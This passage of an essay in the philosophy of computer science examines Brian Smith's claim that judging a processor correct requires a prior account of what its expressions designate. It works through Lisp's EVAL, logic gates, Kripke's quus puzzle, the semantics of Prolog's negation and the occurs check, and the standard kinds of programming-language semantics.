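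Lisp's long and useful history suggests that the confusion causes little trouble in everyday programming, though it doesn't refute that objection. A program that does only arithmetic uses numerals but never refers to the numerals themselves, so EVAL and NORMALISE would treat it alike. Smith acknowledged that in simple cases 2-Lisp's strictness might seem an inconvenience, or even a defect.

The drawbacks show up in programs that handle other programs, and sometimes in ordinary ones. Suppose the variable X holds the arguments 3 and 4, and a programmer wants their sum. In ordinary Lisp she has to write (APPLY '+ X), which quotes the symbol + although she only wants to add. In 2-Lisp she can write (+ . X). Smith listed four situations in which 1-Lisp requires APPLY, and in 2-Lisp only one of them still requires a program to refer to the processor. These examples are evidence of awkwardness,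 but they don't show that programs fail.

A defender of EVAL could also reject Smith's table and hold that numerals designate themselves. Then 2 and '2 would designate the same thing, (+ 1 '2) would be a proper sum, and (EQ 3 '3) would be true. Smith accepted that this is mathematically consistent, but he thought it misrepresented what programmers mean. Addition is an operation on numbers, so under this proposal + would no longer stand for addition. And if the value of x + y were a numeral, anyone asked for that value would first have to know whether to answer in Arabic or Roman numerals.

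The defender can reply that + stands for an operation on numerals that mirrors addition, and that people call it addition for convenience. Running the machine can't settle this disagreement, because both sides predict the same output for every expression. EVAL is wrong about (EQ 3 '3) only if 3 designates a number, and Smith relied on how programmers understand their own numerals to claim that it does.

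## The argument that correctness needs a prior account of designation

The verdict that EVAL is wrong about (EQ 3 '3) rests on a general claim in Smith's 1984 paper about what people need before they can call any processor right or wrong. Smith wrote that the idea of simplifying an expression while keeping its designation makes sense only if structures have a significance prior to, and independent of, the way the processor treats them. Without that assumption, a processor "is merely what it is", so nobody could call it correct, coherent or incoherent.

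The paragraph asserts this more than it argues for it, but Smith's thesis and the rest of the paper contain the reasons. Put together, they make the following argument:

1. Someone who calls a processor correct is comparing what it does with its structures to what those structures designate.
2. The comparison tests the processor only if a processor could fail it.
3. If structures designated whatever the processor's treatment of them implied, no processor could fail.
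4. A processor's behaviour alone doesn't settle what its structures designate.
5. So anyone who calls a processor correct or incorrect needs an account of designation that doesn't come from the processor's behaviour alone.

Premise 3 concerns defining designation by behaviour, and premise 4 concerns discovering it from behaviour. In his thesis, Smith illustrated the problem with defining it by behaviour. Suppose he asks you whether a device he has built in his backyard is correct. You would have to ask what it is supposed to do. If he replied only that it is supposed to do what it does, his answer would not help you, and any other device would also count as correct.

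### What people can prove without designation

Smith granted that people can prove a good deal about a processor without settling what its structures designate:

- that it agrees with another account of it, as when an implementation matches a specification;
- that it always terminates;
- that it uses time or memory in certain ways;
- that programs written for it have certain properties. From a specification of the Algol processor, for example, someone might prove that a program sorts its input.

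The thesis gives an example of the first kind. The Lisp 1.5 manual defines EVAL with a Lisp program, and the computer scientist Michael Gordon proved that running this program gives the same behaviour as running EVAL directly. Smith pointed out that this shows the manual describes EVAL correctly, but not that EVAL itself is correct.

A Lisp system that returns T for (EQ 3 '3) could still pass every test on the list, since it stops, uses little memory, and does what its manual describes. Passing those tests doesn't show that T is the right thing to return. Smith wanted to be able to say that Lisp's designers made (CAR '(A . B)) return A because the expression designates A. Someone who has only the manual has to say instead that the expression means A because the designers made it return A.

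In the sorting example, the choice of specification still depends on what the numerals mean. A program that sorts 9 and 10 as numbers puts 9 first, but one that sorts them as words puts "10" first, because "1" comes before "9". A specification can avoid mentioning numbers by putting shorter numerals first and ordering numerals of equal length by the first digit that differs. Someone can then prove the program correct from the numerals' shapes alone. But people choose this order over the alphabetical one because it matches the order of the numbers.

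The argument also doesn't establish a full standard of correctness. Someone who knows that (CAR '(A . B)) designates the atom A still has to decide whether a processor should return A, as EVAL does, or 'A, as 2-Lisp does. An account of designation lets people state both policies as rules and compare them, but choosing between them takes a further argument. Smith admitted in his thesis that the independence of designation from processing doesn't favour either policy. He preferred rules that preserve designation because most language is about the world rather than about other language, so he thought it natural for a processor to stay at one level.

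### One gate, two functions

Electronic gates are a good test of premise 4 because we can list everything a gate does. For example, one kind of gate has two inputs and one output, each carrying a high or low voltage, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. Someone still has to decide which voltage stands for 1, or true, and which for 0, or false.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high stands for 1 | If low stands for 1 |
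|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If high stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If low stands for 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir cites Ned Block and Mark Sprevak for this example.

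Suppose a customer orders a gate whose output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Whether this gate meets the order depends on which voltage stands for 1. Measuring the gate can't settle that, because both interpretations fit all four rows of the table.

The effect on correctness is easier to see in a slightly larger device. *Content Computation and Externalism*, also by Shagrir, describes a system of two gates that share their inputs. One is the gate above, and the other gives a high output when exactly one input is high. Treat the two outputs as a two-digit binary numeral, with the first gate's output on the left. If high stands for 1, the device adds its inputs correctly: 0 and 0 give 00, 0 and 1 give 01, and 1 and 1 give 10, binary for two. If low stands for 1 instead, the same device always gives an answer that is one too high: 0 and 0 give 01, 0 and 1 give 10, and 1 and 1 give 11.

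Shagrir adds that a similar choice comes earlier, when someone groups physical states into signals. A gate might distinguish three bands of voltage: below 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5, and above 5. Its output is in the top band if both inputs are, in the bottom band if both inputs are, and in the middle band otherwise. If high stands for 1 throughout, this is an AND gate when an engineer draws the line between low and high at 5 volts, and an OR gate when she draws it at 2.5 volts.

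Frances Egan, whom Shagrir was criticising, accepts that people can interpret such a device either way. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the outside facts that determine how it reacts are causal facts about how voltage differences at its sensors affect it, not facts about what represents what. She regards what people take the device to represent as a gloss, which neither explains its behaviour nor determines which computation it performs.

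Egan's view, if right, counts against a stronger claim than Smith's argument needs. Shagrir's *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) defends the claim that semantic properties play an essential role in determining which computing system a physical object is, and reports that several philosophers have challenged the main argument for it. Premise 4 doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. A customer could agree with Egan that the gate's causal organisation makes it the computing device it is, and still need to know which voltage stands for 1 before accepting delivery.

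The gate's surroundings can narrow down what its voltages stand for. Suppose a high input means someone has turned a key, and a high output opens a safe. The safe then opens only when both keys are turned. That is right for a bank that wants two employees present, but wrong for a family that wants either key to work in case the other gets lost. The bank and the family agree on what the voltages stand for but want the safe to do different things. This is another reason why an account of designation isn't a complete standard.

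### Quus and the broken calculator

Nobody can list everything an adding machine should do, because there are infinitely many sums. Saul Kripke made a puzzle out of this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 plus 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, so they can't show that 125 was the answer she should have given.

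Kripke argued that a machine doesn't settle the matter, even though its mechanism also covers sums that nobody has tried. A real machine is finite, so some numbers are too large for it, and it can break down when gears slip or wires melt. To work out from its behaviour which function it computes, an observer must first set the breakdowns aside, but the behaviour doesn't show which events are breakdowns. A designer might have wanted a wire to melt at just that point, in which case the machine would be working as intended.

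So if a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, it is broken if "+" stands for addition and working correctly if "+" stands for quus. The observer of the gate knew its whole behaviour and lacked only an interpretation, but here she also has to decide which part of the behaviour counts.

A statistically minded observer could object to premise 3. Suppose she watches a calculator do a million sums, and all but one of the answers fit addition. She concludes that "+" stands for addition and calls the remaining answer an error. Her account comes from the machine's behaviour, yet the machine got a sum wrong by that account. But a function that is just like addition except for that one sum fits the million answers better than addition does. She prefers addition because it is simpler, or because she knows what people use calculators for, and she didn't learn either reason from watching the machine. The argument's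 conclusion therefore has to say "behaviour alone", because behaviour can be evidence of what a structure designates if the observer also has other grounds to rely on.

Some philosophers would explain malfunction without appealing to what symbols stand for. *Miscomputing Individualistically* combines Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic theory of computation with individualism, the view that what a system computes should not be explained by its relations to things outside it. The paper argues that this combination makes sense of computing errors more easily than the opposing view does. If so, premise 1 describes only one of the things people mean when they call a machine correct.

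### Correct because the standard says so

A language designer might object that people can stipulate what counts as correct. If the Lisp standard defines EQ as comparing what its arguments return, then T is the correct result for (EQ 3 '3), and nobody needs a theory of designation to say so. Programmers often use "correct" this way, for example when two compilers disagree and they look up the standard to see which is right.

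Smith's thesis illustrates his objection to this with an imagined Lisp that has limited space for numerals and returns -27 for (+ 18000000 19000000). A theorist can make this answer correct by saying that "+" stands for a modified addition that gives -27 for these two numbers. Smith thought that such an account subordinates meaning to behaviour. He wanted to say that the expression designates 37 million, so that people could then ask whether -27 is a suitable result. He was happy to allow machines that sometimes return something other than what an expression designates, provided that people could still say that they do.

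The designer can answer that some modified kinds of addition are deliberate and useful. In C, unsigned integer arithmetic starts again from zero once it passes the largest number that fits, and programmers write code that relies on this, so it would be unreasonable to call it a mistake.

The best reply to the designer depends on what the standard specifies. If it specifies that "+" stands for addition that wraps around to zero, it gives an account of designation. That account was not derived from watching a particular machine, so it satisfies the argument's conclusion, which doesn't require designations to be natural or old. If the standard specifies only what a processor must return, then "correct" means that the processor conforms to the standard, and Smith had already granted that people can prove this.

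Someone who settles for conformity to a standard gives up one way of criticising the standard itself. A committee considering whether (EQ 3 '3) ought to return T can't find the answer in the current edition. It needs some other basis for deciding, but that need not be designation, since its members could appeal to convenience, speed or compatibility with old programs.

### Specifications are symbols too

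A specification is a text, so a person checking a machine against it has to know what behaviour the text designates. If she needs a written account to tell her that, she also needs another account to tell her what the symbols in the first one designate. The argument then seems to require an endless series of accounts, which nobody could supply. Kripke's sceptic can object at each step, since a program that contains the word "add" fits quus if "add" stands for quus.

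The regress doesn't start, because people can understand a language without a written account of it, as children do before they learn to read. The rules for decimal numerals use the English phrase "ten times", and readers can apply them without a further rule for that phrase. Smith relied on English in the same way, and called natural language "by definition the locus of what designation is". An account of designation must use words that somebody understands, but that person can use those words without first having an account of them.

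An engineer could also stop the regress by having a program compare the machine's output with a formal specification, since the program doesn't need to understand either. But a successful comparison shows only that two sets of symbols match, and someone still has to understand the specification to know what the machine has got right.

If the account stops at people who understand a language, verdicts about machines depend on those people. The sceptic will ask which fact about them makes "sum" stand for addition rather than quus, and philosophers still disagree on the answer. But if no such fact exists, 125 isn't the right answer to 68 plus 57 either. Appealing to conformity wouldn't help, because the same doubt applies to what a standard requires in untried cases. Since the sceptic's challenge threatens both designation and correctness, it gives us no way to keep correctness without designation.

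### Side effects and independence

Smith's papers seem to conflict over whether designation (Φ) is independent of processing (Ψ). In the 1984 paper, he requires that it be independent. In his 1982 conference paper, he wrote that, except in purely declarative languages such as logic, Φ "cannot be wholly determined independent of" Ψ. He hadn't changed his mind in between, since he wrote in the 1984 paper too, two pages before the argument, that the two accounts "cannot be told independently". In the abstract of his thesis, he calls for independent accounts but grants in the same sentence that side effects may force people to formulate them together.

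The difficulty comes from expressions such as (+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A)), where what the last A designates depends on what the processor has just done.

But the rules of the account are the same whatever the processor does. A variable always designates whatever its binding designates, and the processor's earlier steps only supply the binding. The word "today" similarly refers to a different date each day without changing its meaning. The account can therefore still reveal a mistake. If the processor binds A to 2 and then returns 4 for the whole expression, the result is wrong because the expression designates three.

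A different fault is harder to catch. Suppose the processor carries out (SETQ A 2) but binds A to 7. If we take the binding from the machine, A designates seven and the whole expression designates eight. The machine returns 8, so nothing seems wrong, although SETQ has failed. To find the fault, we have to specify what SETQ should have done. We could do this in terms of processing, by stating which binding A should have afterwards, or in terms of designation, by requiring that A afterwards designate whatever 2 designates.

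Either way, the standard has to include something about how the processor ought to change the context, as Smith's combined function Σ does. So "independent" in the 1984 paper has to mean that an account of designation doesn't take its rules from what a particular processor happens to do, though it can still mention processing. In that sense, the 1982 and 1984 papers are compatible.

Some commands fall outside the argument. Smith found it difficult to say what, if anything, (QUIT) or (GO LOOP) designates. A processor that carries on after (QUIT) is broken because it hasn't done what the command is for, and premise 1 doesn't cover that kind of fault.

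### Where the facts about designation come from

Smith based his account of designation on the way programmers understand Lisp, rather than on the processor alone. This made the account an empirical claim, but he thought it "unarguable" that Lisp's numerals designate numbers, on the grounds that nobody could learn the language without learning this.

His thesis supports the claim with examples of how programmers teach and talk. Smith observed that a teacher would tell a beginner that NIL stands for "false" before explaining why (EQUAL 3 4) returns NIL. Programmers also use Lisp terms as descriptions in English, such as "the CAR of that list" for its first item. If a student asks what (LAMBDA (X) (+ X Y)) means, a teacher could describe what EVAL does with it, but would then have no good answer when the student asks why EVAL works that way.

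Smith's most detailed example is SETF, a command then new to the MACLISP dialect. (SETF (CAR X) 4) changes the first item of the list X to 4. Some programmers explained SETF by saying that after (SETF A B), evaluating A returns B. But a system could meet that description by redefining CAR to return 4 for every list, or by giving X a new list that starts with 4. Programmers instead want SETF to change the first item of the list that X already stands for, and Smith concluded that they must understand (CAR X) as a description of that item.

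A longer description of the behaviour would also exclude the unwanted results if it specified which part of memory should change and required the rest to stay the same. So SETF is evidence about how programmers think, but it doesn't show that a purely behavioural definition is impossible.

The way programmers talk doesn't always support Smith, either. He reported that nearly all programmers, when asked what QUOTE means, said that it holds off the evaluator for one step, which describes processing. He set this answer aside because he thought it obvious that (QUOTE X) names X. But if we count their talk about CAR as evidence that they think in terms of designation, we should also count their answer about QUOTE as evidence that they sometimes don't. Smith offered well-chosen examples rather than a survey, so it remains uncertain how far programmers share his account.

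The evidence is strongest for numerals. People learn at school what "3" stands for, and they bring that knowledge to Lisp. But programmers learn the word CAR along with the operation, and much of what they know about it may come from watching what the machine returns. For terms like this, it is harder to show that people's understanding is independent of the processor.

### What "prior" has to mean

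"Prior" could mean that structures have designations whether or not anyone has described them, that someone can state those designations, or that someone wrote them down before building the system.

The argument shows only that designations must exist if processors are to be right or wrong in Smith's sense, so a critic could respond by giving up that sense of correctness. The case that Lisp's structures do designate things rests on the evidence about programmers.

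Someone must also be able to state the designations, because the conclusion is about what people can say. Suppose divers recover an old calculating machine with unfamiliar marks on its dials. The marks presumably stood for something, so the machine was either accurate or inaccurate, but nobody can say which until someone works out what the marks stood for.

How much a person must be able to state about what symbols designate depends on the verdict she wants to give. To tell that a till has added up a bill wrongly, a shopkeeper needs to know only which amounts the numerals stand for, not what an interpretation function is. But someone who wants to prove that a processor handles every expression correctly needs general rules for what expressions designate, just as a logician needs truth tables to prove that modus ponens is sound.

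The argument doesn't show that someone must write down the designations before building the system, because whether a result fits what an expression designates doesn't depend on when anyone wrote the account. Smith put his own account of designation into words only once 3-Lisp was running, even though in his thesis he called it a prerequisite for designing his dialects and denied that it was a way of analysing them afterwards.

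Writing the account of designation first has a practical advantage, because an account written afterwards is easy to adjust until the machine's behaviour counts as correct. Smith declined to make such an adjustment for EQ. An account written later can still be a fair test if the evidence for it comes from outside the machine, as when people already knew what the numerals stood for.

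## Prolog, an interpreter that answers to logic

For Lisp, Smith had to supply his own account of what expressions designate. Prolog is easier to judge because a program in its basic form is a set of sentences in first-order logic, and logicians had worked out when such sentences are true decades before Prolog existed. We can therefore compare what the interpreter derives from a program with what logically follows from it.

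Prolog came out of an attempt to process French by computer. In *The birth of Prolog*, Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) recall that the project did not aim to produce a programming language, but that they had a preliminary version of Prolog at the end of 1971 and a more definitive one a year later.

### One program, two readings

A small program about a family might contain four clauses:

1. parent(ann, bob)
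2. parent(bob, cara)
3. ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)
4. ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Z) and ancestor(Z, Y)

Real Prolog uses punctuation for "if" and "and". Capital letters are variables, and a clause holds whatever they stand for. Each clause has one conclusion and any number of conditions, none of which contains "not". Logicians call these Horn clauses.

We can read clause 4 as a statement that anyone whose child is an ancestor of Y is also an ancestor of Y. We can also read it as an instruction: to show that X is an ancestor of Y, find a child Z of X and show that Z is an ancestor of Y. In Smith's terms, the statement belongs to Φ and the instruction to Ψ.

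### What follows from the program

A fact follows from the program if it is true in every model of the program. There are infinitely many models, so nobody can check them all, but for Horn clauses checking a single model is enough. In a Herbrand model, every name stands for itself, and the model is a set of basic facts that count as true. Three names and two relations give 18 possible facts, from parent(ann, ann) to ancestor(cara, cara). A set of these facts is a model of the program if it makes all four clauses true.

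The set of all 18 facts is a model, although it includes the fact that Cara is her own parent. The smallest model, called the least Herbrand model, contains only the facts that all the Herbrand models share. These shared facts form a model because if they include a clause's conditions, then every Herbrand model contains those conditions and therefore the conclusion, so the conclusion is also shared.

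We can also build this model from below. We start with no facts and, at each stage, add every conclusion whose conditions we already have:

| Stage | Facts added |
|---|---|
| 1 | parent(ann, bob), parent(bob, cara) |
| 2 | ancestor(ann, bob), ancestor(bob, cara) |
| 3 | ancestor(ann, cara) |
| 4 | none |

In *Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs*, Sergot (2005) uses T for the operation that takes a set of facts and returns the conclusions the clauses yield from it in one step. The five facts in the table are the least fixed point of T, the smallest set I for which T(I) = I.

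The test compares the interpreter with the least Herbrand model, in which "ann" stands for the word "ann". But each stage adds only facts that the clauses make true in every model, so the five facts hold whoever the names stand for. The other 13 are false in the least Herbrand model, so they don't follow from the clauses. To call Prolog's answers sound, we need to know what "if" and "and" mean, but not who Ann is. *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) gives a formula that means humans are men or women. If someone takes its predicates to stand for sets of mathematical objects, the same formula means that A = B ∪ C.

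### How the interpreter finds a proof

Prolog works backwards from a question by a method called resolution. For ancestor(ann, cara), it takes these steps:

1. Clause 3 would require parent(ann, cara), which matches nothing, so Prolog tries clause 4.
2. Clause 4 requires parent(ann, Z) and ancestor(Z, cara).
3. The condition parent(ann, Z) matches clause 1 if Z is bob, which leaves ancestor(bob, cara).
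4. Clause 3 reduces this to parent(bob, cara), which is clause 2. Nothing remains to prove, so the answer is yes.

The matching is called unification. It looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical.

Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski published the central result about such programs in 1976, in *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language*. They showed that the least Herbrand model, the least fixed point and the set of facts provable by resolution are the same set. Resolution is therefore sound and complete for Horn clauses, which is the kind of result Smith wanted for Lisp. Apt and van Emden's *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming* later used least fixed points to characterise the successful runs of SLD-resolution, the form of resolution Prolog is based on.

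### A missing answer and a wrong one

The theorem guarantees that a proof exists for every fact that follows, but an interpreter still has to find it. Prolog tries clauses in the order the programmer wrote them and works on the leftmost condition first. If a line of search fails, Prolog backtracks to its last choice. According to Prolog Heritage's *1972*, the original Marseille interpreter already proved conditions in order and backtracked.

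Suppose a programmer replaces clauses 3 and 4 with these two, in this order:

- ancestor(X, Y) if ancestor(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)
- ancestor(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)

The least Herbrand model still contains the same five facts. But when someone asks for ancestor(ann, cara), Prolog applies the new first clause and has to prove ancestor(ann, Z). It applies the same clause to that condition, gets another condition of the same form, and continues until it runs out of memory. Programmers call such a clause left-recursive. The answer follows from the program, but Prolog never gives it, so completeness fails. Soundness isn't affected, because Prolog doesn't give a wrong answer.

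If the programmer swaps the two clauses, Prolog finds the answer but still runs forever on ancestor(cara, ann). Completeness doesn't require it to stop on that query, because the fact doesn't follow from the program.

Kowalski, in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, held that an algorithm's logic determines its meaning, while its control, the strategy for using the logic, affects only its efficiency. On this view the fault lies in Prolog's control. An interpreter that gave every branch of the search a turn would find the proof, though it would need more memory. Calling this a difference in efficiency understates it, because Prolog's search here never ends.

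Prolog can also give wrong answers. Let s(X) stand for the number after X, and consider this program:

- less(X, s(X))
- foolish if less(Y, Y)

The first clause means that every number is less than the next one, and the second means that "foolish" holds if some number is less than itself. No number is less than itself, so both clauses can be true of the ordinary numbers while "foolish" is false, which means "foolish" doesn't follow from them.

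To prove "foolish", Prolog has to match less(Y, Y) with less(X, s(X)), which requires X and s(X) to be the same expression. No finite expression contains itself, so the match should fail. Detecting this takes an extra step, the occurs check, which looks for the variable inside the expression about to become its value. Most Prolog systems omit this check, make X a structure that points back to itself, and answer that "foolish" is true, which is unsound. artint.info's *13.5 Function Symbols* has a similar example and gives speed as the reason for omitting the check.

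The manual for SICStus, a widely used Prolog system, describes the omission as a conscious design decision rather than a bug. Without the check, matching a variable with an expression takes the same short time whatever the expression's length, whereas the check makes the time grow at least in proportion to that length.

The ISO standard for Prolog includes unification both with and without the occurs check, according to *8.2 Term unification*, a page of the GNU Prolog manual. The "=" operation unifies two expressions without the check, and "unify_with_occurs_check" includes it. A system whose ordinary unification omits the check can therefore conform to the standard and still be unsound. Someone who equates correctness with conformity would have to accept Prolog's answer of yes to "foolish" as correct.

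Some programmers relied on the omission. On Usenet in 1992, Matthew Huntbach wrote that his programs built circular structures intentionally, and asked what was wrong with that. Pereira (1992) replied that if one thinks of Prolog programs as sentences of first-order logic, answers derived without the check are in general unsound. This objection is conditional, and Huntbach could avoid it by letting expressions stand for infinite objects such as s(s(s(…))), so that X = s(X) has a solution and "foolish" does follow. But then the variables would no longer range only over ordinary numbers.

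### Negation before it had a meaning

No Horn program entails that anything is false. The set of all 18 facts was a model of the family program, and in that model even the sentence "Cara is not her own parent" is false. But people often want negative answers. *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases* (Brass, 2017) describes a library program that lists a book called Llo87 and records only a different book, Ull89, as borrowed. It doesn't logically follow that Llo87 is available, because the program never rules out that someone has borrowed it.

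Prolog reaches that conclusion by a rule called negation as failure. To prove "not A", it tries to prove A, and if the attempt fails, it treats "not A" as proven. CLIP Lab points out that if the attempt to prove A never ends, the attempt to prove "not A" never ends either.

The Marseille group added this rule in 1975. According to Denecker and colleagues, the rule was unsound under the accepted reading of programs as Horn clauses, but many of its conclusions seemed justified and it had many useful applications. Researchers therefore kept it and looked for a semantics that would make it sound. Smith faced a similar choice over EQ, but kept his account of designation and changed the language.

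Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, proposed that a program leaves an assumption unstated. The library program contains the fact borrowed(Ull89), and readers assume that nothing else is borrowed. Clark made this explicit by changing "if" to "if and only if", so that X is borrowed if and only if X is Ull89. He also added that different names stand for different things. The program with these changes is known as Clark's completion, and it implies that nobody has borrowed Llo87. According to artint.info's *15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the "not" in the completion is the ordinary negation of logic.

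Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negated facts that follow from the completed program. His account came three years after the rule, but it still exposes mistakes in Prolog. Suppose a programmer writes:

- available(X) if not borrowed(X) and book(X)

When someone asks whether any book is available, Prolog evaluates "not borrowed(X)" first, before X has a value. It tries to prove borrowed(X) and succeeds with X = Ull89, so the clause fails and Prolog answers no. This answer is wrong, because the completion entails that Llo87 is available. If the programmer puts book(X) first, Prolog answers correctly, although the order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic.

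### Three accounts of two lines

Clark's proposal had rivals, and a very short program is enough to separate them:

- p if not q
- q if not p

Prolog loops on it, because proving p requires failing to prove q, and proving q requires failing to prove p.

Clark's completion turns the lines into "p if and only if not q" and "q if and only if not p". Exactly one of p and q must be true, but the completion doesn't determine which.

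Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, began instead with a guess M about which facts are true. They then simplified the program in the light of the guess:

1. Delete every rule with a condition "not B" where B is in M.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Find the least Herbrand model of what is left, which contains no negation.

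If this model is the same as M, then M is a stable model. In effect, a stable model is a set of beliefs that someone could hold on the basis of the program and get back by reasoning from it. The two-line program allows four guesses:

| Guess M | Rules left | Least model | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | p; q | p and q | no |
| p | p | p | yes |
| q | q | q | yes |
| p and q | none | nothing | no |

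In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one stable model. This program has two, and they thought it hardly possible to prefer one because the program is symmetrical, so they assigned it no meaning. Researchers later found a use for such programs in answer set programming, which Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński describe. Each stable model represents a solution to a search problem. If p means that a nurse works the day shift and q that she works the night shift, the two stable models are two possible rosters.

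*The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) allows a third truth value, "undefined". The table above also shows how to compute it. Guessing that nothing is true gives p and q, so at most these two can be true. Guessing that both are true gives nothing, so neither has to be true. Further rounds repeat these two results, so p and q are both undefined.

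The choice matters for programs about games. Gelfond and Lifschitz discuss a rule that makes a position winning if the player can move from it to a position that is not winning for the opponent. If the game has a single move, from position 1 to position 2, the only stable model makes 1 winning and 2 not winning. They wrote that Prolog handles this program correctly relative to their semantics. But adding a move from 2 back to 1 gives the program two stable models, and they called the resulting program meaningless.

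Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* works through a game with a loop of this kind between positions a and b. Each stable model makes one of them winning, while the well-founded model leaves both undefined. In the game itself, the players would move back and forth forever and neither would win. Someone who wants the program to describe the game therefore has a good reason to prefer the well-founded account, just as the person drawing up rosters has a reason to prefer stable models.

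### Judging by an account written later

Prolog's negation shows that a system can be built before anyone writes down what its symbols mean, although judging it correct still depends on an account of those meanings. Clark's completion gives such an account without mentioning search or failure, so he had to prove that Prolog's negation-as-failure rule agrees with it. The library example shows that his proof doesn't cover everything Prolog does.

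Denecker and colleagues describe the aim as finding a semantics under which Prolog's existing rule is sound, so a critic could object that the researchers chose these accounts to excuse the rule. But the researchers also had evidence from outside Prolog, because people already read a list of borrowed books as complete. Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, adds that several researchers independently arrived at the idea of stable models in somewhat different forms, which suggests that it wasn't just one group's excuse.

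Competing accounts are harder to deal with, because the same behaviour can be complete by one and incomplete by another:

| Program | Clark's completion | Stable models | Well-founded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| p if not q | p true, q false | one: p | p true, q false |
| p if not q; q if not p | exactly one is true | two: p, or q | both undefined |
| p if not p | contradiction | none | p undefined |
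| p if p | leaves p open | one: nothing true | p false |

In the third row, the completion makes p true if and only if p is false, as artint.info's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes for a program of the same form.

In the last row, Prolog loops on the query "not p". Under stable models or the well-founded semantics, p is false, so Prolog fails to derive a conclusion that holds. Under Clark's completion, "not p" doesn't follow, so the same loop misses nothing. Anyone who calls Prolog complete or incomplete here has to name the semantics they are using and, if someone prefers a different one, defend it on grounds other than the run itself.

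Even people who agree on the mathematics can disagree about what a program means. Denecker and colleagues consider the one-line program "p if not q", for which all three accounts give the same single model. In their example, an earthquake has separated a man from his family and he has no news of them; p means that he is unhappy, and q means that his family is safe. If "not" means "he does not know that", the program describes his situation correctly, since he is unhappy whether or not they are safe. If "not" is ordinary negation and the program is a complete definition, it implies that his family is not safe, which may be false.

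In another example, ordinary negation is the right reading. If q means that Lincoln is alive and p that he is dead, the program correctly implies that he is dead because he is not alive. Reading "not" as "does not know that" would allow him to be both alive and dead. Two programmers could therefore run this program, get the same output and still disagree about what it means. In the earthquake example, Prolog's answer of "no" to q is right about what the man knows but may be wrong about his family.

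## What programming-language semantics covers and where it stops

Logic programmers borrowed logic's existing account of what Horn clauses mean. Most programs are not sentences of logic, so computer scientists have developed other methods for giving an exact semantics to ordinary languages such as C. One of these methods assigns every phrase of a program a denotation. Smith argued that this differs from the account of designation he found missing from Lisp, despite the similar name.

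### Three accounts of one assignment

One of Smith's examples comes from a program that controls a lift:

current-floor ← current-floor − 1

In an assignment, the variable on the left takes the value of the expression on the right. The three main kinds of semantics for an assignment all use a state, which records the value of every variable at a given moment.

An operational semantics consists of rules for the steps of a program's run. The rule for assignment is that if the expression E has the value n in state s, then carrying out x ← E in s leads to the state s[x ↦ n], which is the same as s except that x has the value n. For example, if current-floor is 7, then current-floor − 1 has the value 6, so carrying out current-floor ← current-floor − 1 leads to a state in which current-floor is 6.

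Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey set out the denotational approach in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971). It assigns a mathematical object to every phrase, and builds the object for a whole phrase from the objects for its parts. A statement denotes a function from states to states:

⟦x ← E⟧(s) = s[x ↦ ⟦E⟧(s)]

The double brackets mean "the denotation of". The lift's assignment denotes the function that maps each state to an otherwise identical state in which current-floor is one lower.

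For a single assignment, this hardly differs from the operational rule. The difference shows in loops, such as one that repeats the assignment until current-floor is 0. An operational semantics has rules for repeating the loop, while a denotational semantics must specify one function for the whole loop. Scott's method builds this function in stages, much like the least model of a Prolog program. At the first stage, the function has a value only for states where current-floor is already 0. The next stage adds states where it is 1, the one after adds states where it is 2, and so on. The finished function maps every state with current-floor at 0 or above to a state where it is 0. It has no value for a lift that starts in the basement at −1, because the loop never ends.

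Tony Hoare introduced axiomatic semantics in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), which gives rules for proving that if one condition holds before a statement runs, another holds afterwards. The rule for assignment works backwards. A condition P holds after x ← E if P, with E written in place of x, holds beforehand. For example, if the lift must not go below floor 1, the condition after current-floor ← current-floor − 1 is current-floor ≥ 1. The condition beforehand is then current-floor − 1 ≥ 1, so current-floor must be at least 2. An engineer can use this rule without following any particular run.

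People can test one kind of semantics against another. Suppose that "current-floor" and "displayed-floor" are two names for the same place in memory. Hoare's assignment rule lets someone prove that if displayed-floor is 7 before the assignment current-floor ← 6, it is still 7 afterwards, because the condition doesn't contain the name "current-floor". But the language's operational rules show that displayed-floor is 6 afterwards. Hoare's rule is therefore sound only where different names refer to different places in memory.

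An adequacy theorem connects the operational and denotational accounts. Plotkin proved one for PCF, a small functional language, in *LCF Considered as a Programming Language* (1977). For any complete program that computes a number, the operational rules lead to the numeral n if and only if the program denotes the number n. So a programmer can replace one part of a program with another that has the same denotation without changing the program's result. The converse fails in Plotkin's standard model, where some phrases have different denotations even though exchanging them never changes the result of a PCF program.

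One half of Plotkin's theorem has the same form as Smith's rule for 2-Lisp, which requires a result to designate the same thing as the original expression. But Smith warned in his 1984 paper that his distinction between what a structure designates (Φ) and what the processor does with it (Ψ) differs from the one between denotational and operational semantics.

### An interpreter that leaves a question open

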